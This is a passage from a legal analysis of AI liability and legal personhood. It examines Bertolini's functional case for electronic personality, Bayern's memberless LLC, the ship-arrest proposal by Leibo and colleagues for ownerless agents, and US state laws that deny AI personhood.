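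The Commission withdrew the proposal that year (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members asked for new legislation, and the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates how companies develop and supply AI systems, and does not include harmonised rules on compensating people injured by those systems.

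Incidents involving AI agents have added to the pressure for new rules. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei and the policy researcher Risto Uuk, that the debate now extends to harm during testing, before a system goes on the market. According to Stanciuc, the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

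The revised Product Liability Directive is further along, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that producers can be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to provide security updates, as long as they control the software. He reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent the necessary bill to parliament. An EU directive generally creates duties for private companies only through national law, so people injured in Austria may have to wait for the new rules.

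Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses a customer's money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The article contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

Bertolini criticises the directive for excluding damage to the defective product itself, which may be the largest loss when an expensive autonomous machine fails. He also objects that it keeps the development-risk defence, which lets producers avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time. This defence may be especially useful to producers of learning machines. If the delivery robot was not defective, the cyclist must still rely on national liability law, which varies between member states.

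## When Bertolini would allow legal personality for a class of AI systems

Legal personality can be used to compensate accident victims, but lawmakers gave it to companies for other reasons. In his 2020 study, Bertolini examined those reasons and then asked whether any class of AI system presents a similar need.

### Why the law makes companies persons

Suppose 200 investors want to run a factory. Bertolini points out that they could do so without a company if they all signed every employment contract, or if they appointed someone to hire staff, buy materials and sell the products on their behalf. This would be slow and expensive, whereas a company signs each contract once, in its own name. Bertolini relies on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that managing resources inside a firm can cost less than trading for everything on the market. Creditors benefit too, because without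 a company they would have to pursue the investors one by one.

A company's creditors gain more if the company has property of its own. If an investor runs up gambling debts, the company's suppliers have a claim on its assets ahead of the investor's personal creditors. Investors also can't withdraw their share of the company's machinery whenever they like. In turn, limited liability protects the investors' own houses and savings. Bertolini considers this protection for investors the most important effect, because people would hesitate to invest if they could lose everything they owned.

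Separate personality also lets a state tax a company differently from its owners, for instance by granting allowances for research. Companies must register, and under the EU directive that Bertolini cites, they must disclose their statutes, their accounts and the names of the people who manage and represent them.

Legal personality does not imply that a company has moral status. Bertolini uses criminal law to show how broadly this legal fiction can apply. Belgian and French courts can convict companies of crimes, although a company has no mind and cannot intend anything. Convicting the company is useful when so many people in a large organisation share a decision that prosecutors cannot prove any one person's guilt, and taking away the company's profits removes its financial reason to offend.

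### The conditions for AI systems

Bertolini and Episcopo would let lawmakers grant legal personality to a specific class of AI applications if doing so met a technical legal need better than other tools, such as strict liability or insurance.

The class must be specific because what people use a system for matters as much as how it works. Bertolini gives the example of facial recognition, which raises few problems when it unlocks a phone and many when a state uses it for mass surveillance.

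The needs that Bertolini and Episcopo recognise come from company law. Personality might simplify legal relations, make it possible to trace a system and the people with an interest in it, or segregate assets and limit liability. The 2020 study adds separate taxation. When comparing personality with other tools, they think the size of the market and any market failures matter much more than whether the machine can learn. A simple program could therefore qualify when a far more capable one did not. Paragraph 59(f) took nearly the opposite approach, starting with the most sophisticated robots.

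If lawmakers identified a suitable class of AI systems, they could apply existing company rules to it or create a new kind of legal person with its own rules on capital, insurance and tax. Bertolini compares this new kind to associations and foundations, which are legal persons but follow different rules from companies.

### A service built by many firms

Bertolini's fullest example is an AI system that gives advice and analyses data for many clients over the internet. Other businesses modify its code to suit particular clients, and the system changes as it operates. A client who loses money because of bad advice may not be able to find out which business made the mistake.

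Bertolini suggests that the system could be a legal person, with a registration, a minimum capital and possibly compulsory insurance. The businesses that contributed to it would hold shares, receive part of its earnings and bear part of its liabilities. The client would sue the system, and the businesses would settle accounts among themselves afterwards.

In an invented example, four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the shares, and the system's bad advice costs a client €200,000. The client collects the whole sum from the system's assets without having to work out who was at fault, though somebody else may still have to. If nobody can trace the mistake, the firms give up €80,000, €60,000, €40,000 and €20,000 of their profits. If they trace it to the smallest shareholder, they can withhold that firm's profits or reduce its stake.

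The firms could achieve this by forming a company themselves. Bertolini accepts that this is "a valid argument" against his proposal, but replies that the firms may not want to. A microprocessor manufacturer, for example, may refuse to share profits and liabilities with a software developer. A law that created an electronic person could force them to do so.

This reply gives lawmakers a reason to compel the firms, but they could do so without a new legal person. They could make one firm strictly liable and let it recover money from the others, which Bertolini prefers in most cases. They could also let the client claim the full amount from any of the firms, an approach he praised in the Expert Group's report. Forced shareholding is more intrusive than either rule. Someone would have to decide who counts as a contributor, how many shares a chip supplier gets and what happens when a contributor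 goes bankrupt.

Bertolini mentions a lighter alternative in a footnote. In large construction projects, the participants agree in advance which of them will bear each risk. Lawmakers could forbid the sale of a robot until its makers had produced a similar agreement, so that a victim would know whom to sue.

He also concedes that an ordinary corporation running the advice service "could lead to equivalent results". An electronic person might still differ in its taxes, capital, insurance and internal organisation. But lawmakers can impose special rules on companies in particular industries, as they do for banks, so these differences do not require a new kind of legal person either.

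### Trading software and rights in AI output

Bertolini's next example is high-frequency trading, in which programs place large numbers of orders within fractions of a second. He cites concerns that these programs worsen falls in prices by selling aggressively when markets become uncertain. He argues that if each program were a registered legal person, regulators could see who had an interest in it and hold those people responsible for distorting the market.

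The need here is mostly for information, which a register can provide without making anything a legal person. States register cars, for instance, in their owners' names. MiFID II, the 2014 EU directive that Bertolini cites for the definition of high-frequency trading, already requires investment firms to notify regulators if they trade by algorithm. The company disclosure rules he cites cover managers and accounts but not current shareholders, so lawmakers would still have to specifically require the names of the people who profit from a program. They could require the trading firm to provide those names. Personality would be more useful if each program needed its own capital, but a firm can already provide that through a subsidiary.

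Bertolini's remaining example is inventions and creative works that AI systems produce. Where people dispute who owns such output, he suggests that an electronic person could hold the patent or copyright, and that its shareholders could divide the income. Anyone who wanted a licence would then deal with one owner. But the rival claimants would still have to agree on how to divide the shares, so much of the dispute would remain. Lawmakers could instead give the right directly to the user or the developer. Legal personality also would not settle whether the output qualifies for protection. A company can own a copyright, but US law, for example, requires the work to have a human author.

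### A company with no members

A machine might obtain something close to legal personality without any new law. Bertolini cites the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2015 that limited liability company law in some US states makes this possible. Owners of these companies have great freedom to decide how to run them. Someone could set up a company, write into its founding agreement that it will act as an algorithm directs, and then withdraw as its owner. If state law allowed the company to continue without owners, it could own property and sign contracts while software made its decisions.

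Bayern argued from what people can already do by agreement. Two people can agree that a debt ends when a program produces a certain output, even though the program is not a person. A robot's owner could also keep the robot's earnings in a bank account and use them to buy it a house. Bayern concluded that legal personhood begins to look mostly like "a bookkeeping mechanism".

Bayern's device is a possible answer to the objection in the 2018 open letter that a company needs human beings to direct it. But it is poorly suited to Bertolini's purpose for personality, which is to identify the people who profit from a system and make them share its costs. A company without members has no such people. The device also weakens the case for a new status, since a business that wants software to run a company may already be able to arrange it. Bertolini reports the argument as a possibility under some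 state laws but does not recommend such companies.

### Two refusals that Bertolini finds too broad

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the best-known functional case against personhood for AI in 2017. They accepted that lawmakers could make an AI system a legal person, and that the idea had some emotional and economic appeal, but judged doing so "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They worried mainly that an electronic person that violated somebody's rights might be hard to hold to account, and thought this outweighed the "highly precarious" moral interests that legal personality might protect. They also discussed earlier legal fictions of personhood that had led to abuse or incoherence.

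Bertolini and Episcopo agree that these problems may be decisive in some cases, but think a narrow status designed for a particular function could sometimes be justified. The two sides disagree partly because they count different things as benefits. Bryson and her co-authors weigh the danger to victims against the moral interests of machines, which Bertolini considers irrelevant to the functional question. He instead counts coordination, transparency and investment, and would reduce the danger to victims by requiring capital and insurance. His criticism would be more persuasive if he had an example where personality was clearly the best tool.

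Parliament gave a different reason in its October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI. It concluded that legal personality was unnecessary because whatever an AI system does can almost always be traced to someone who built, deployed or tampered with it. The law can make that person or company pay for the harm.

Bertolini and Episcopo consider this conclusion "excessively broad". They argue that company personality is not useless just because people could also manage a company's affairs through bundles of contracts. They blame Parliament's attempt to write uniform rules for technologies that existing law treats separately, from trading software to medical systems.

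The comparison with companies is logically correct, since a tool can be useful without being necessary, but it adds little to the case for AI personhood. The factory's 200 investors would need a costly set of contracts if companies did not exist, but the businesses behind an AI system can already form a company. Bertolini therefore has to show that an electronic person would improve on a company, and his examples do not establish this. Parliament was also writing about civil liability, and he later reached a similar conclusion on that subject.

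### Bertolini's verdict in 2025

In 2020, Bertolini preferred other tools to legal personality for "most of, if not all," existing applications. His view was firmer in 2025, when he concluded that civil liability does not seem to require legal personality for machines because strict liability and insurance are "preferable and more adequate".

The verdict largely rules out Bertolini's example of the advice service, where the main purpose of personality was to give clients one party to sue. In a footnote, however, he allows that personality might address other concerns in capital markets regulation and intellectual property, where the need has little to do with compensating accident victims. He refers readers to his 2024 book, *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità civile*, and to other scholars' work on market manipulation by AI trading systems.

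### Software without an owner

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) have proposed functional personality for a case that Bertolini's examples do not cover. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, continues to run for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. If contributors around the world wrote its code, the victim may find nobody to sue.

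Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, take their solution from maritime law. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so the law lets claimants sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner does not appear, sell it to pay the claimants. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would need what the researchers call an address, a stable identity through which people can find it and impose consequences on it. An official register or a cryptographic identity might provide one.

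Like Bertolini, they set aside consciousness and ask what a legal status would achieve. They also want lawmakers to choose rights and duties separately for each context. A court could then sanction an AI system that had no right to vote, for example. Unlike Bertolini and Episcopo, they treat even human personhood as a status that communities confer.

The case for a new rule is stronger for the ownerless agent than for the advice service, because there may be no firms available to form a company. But the rule may not need to create a legal person. Lawmakers could let courts seize the funds an agent controls without giving the agent any general power to own property or sign contracts. They could also put duties on the company that rents servers to the agent, since that company is easier to identify.

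Arresting software may also work less well than arresting a ship. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, so its owner has a strong reason to come forward. Software can run in many copies, and an agent may have spent its money before the court acts. A register would help only with registered agents, and an agent that has lost its owner, or was meant to hide one, is among the least likely to be registered.

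### American laws against AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out legal personality for AI by statute. At least nine legislatures have passed or considered laws denying AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Idaho passed the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota and Utah. A Tennessee bill that excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code became law in April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025).

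Many of these laws did not begin as a response to AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, a 2026 law review article, says the sponsor of Idaho's law warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's law covers land, weather and plants as well as AI, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", a concern closer to the European debate. The state's House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. But in June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations.

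The wording of the laws determines whether they would exclude the narrow status Bertolini leaves open. The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and defined legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual". The ban therefore covers a status like a corporation's, even for a single class of trading software. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) is less precise. It denies AI "personhood" and adds that companies the state recognised before July 2022 keep their status.

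Rost objects that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. He suggests that Oklahoma could have required its legislature to renew the ban after ten years. He overstates the problem when he writes that such laws close the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. His objection also mostly concerns consciousness, whereas a state might want to register trading programs as persons without believing they are conscious. Utah would have to change its statute to do so, but it could still impose strict liability, compulsory insurance or a register of owners.

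An Ohio bill would go further and bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The leadership ban could also affect Bayern's arrangement, in which the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions.
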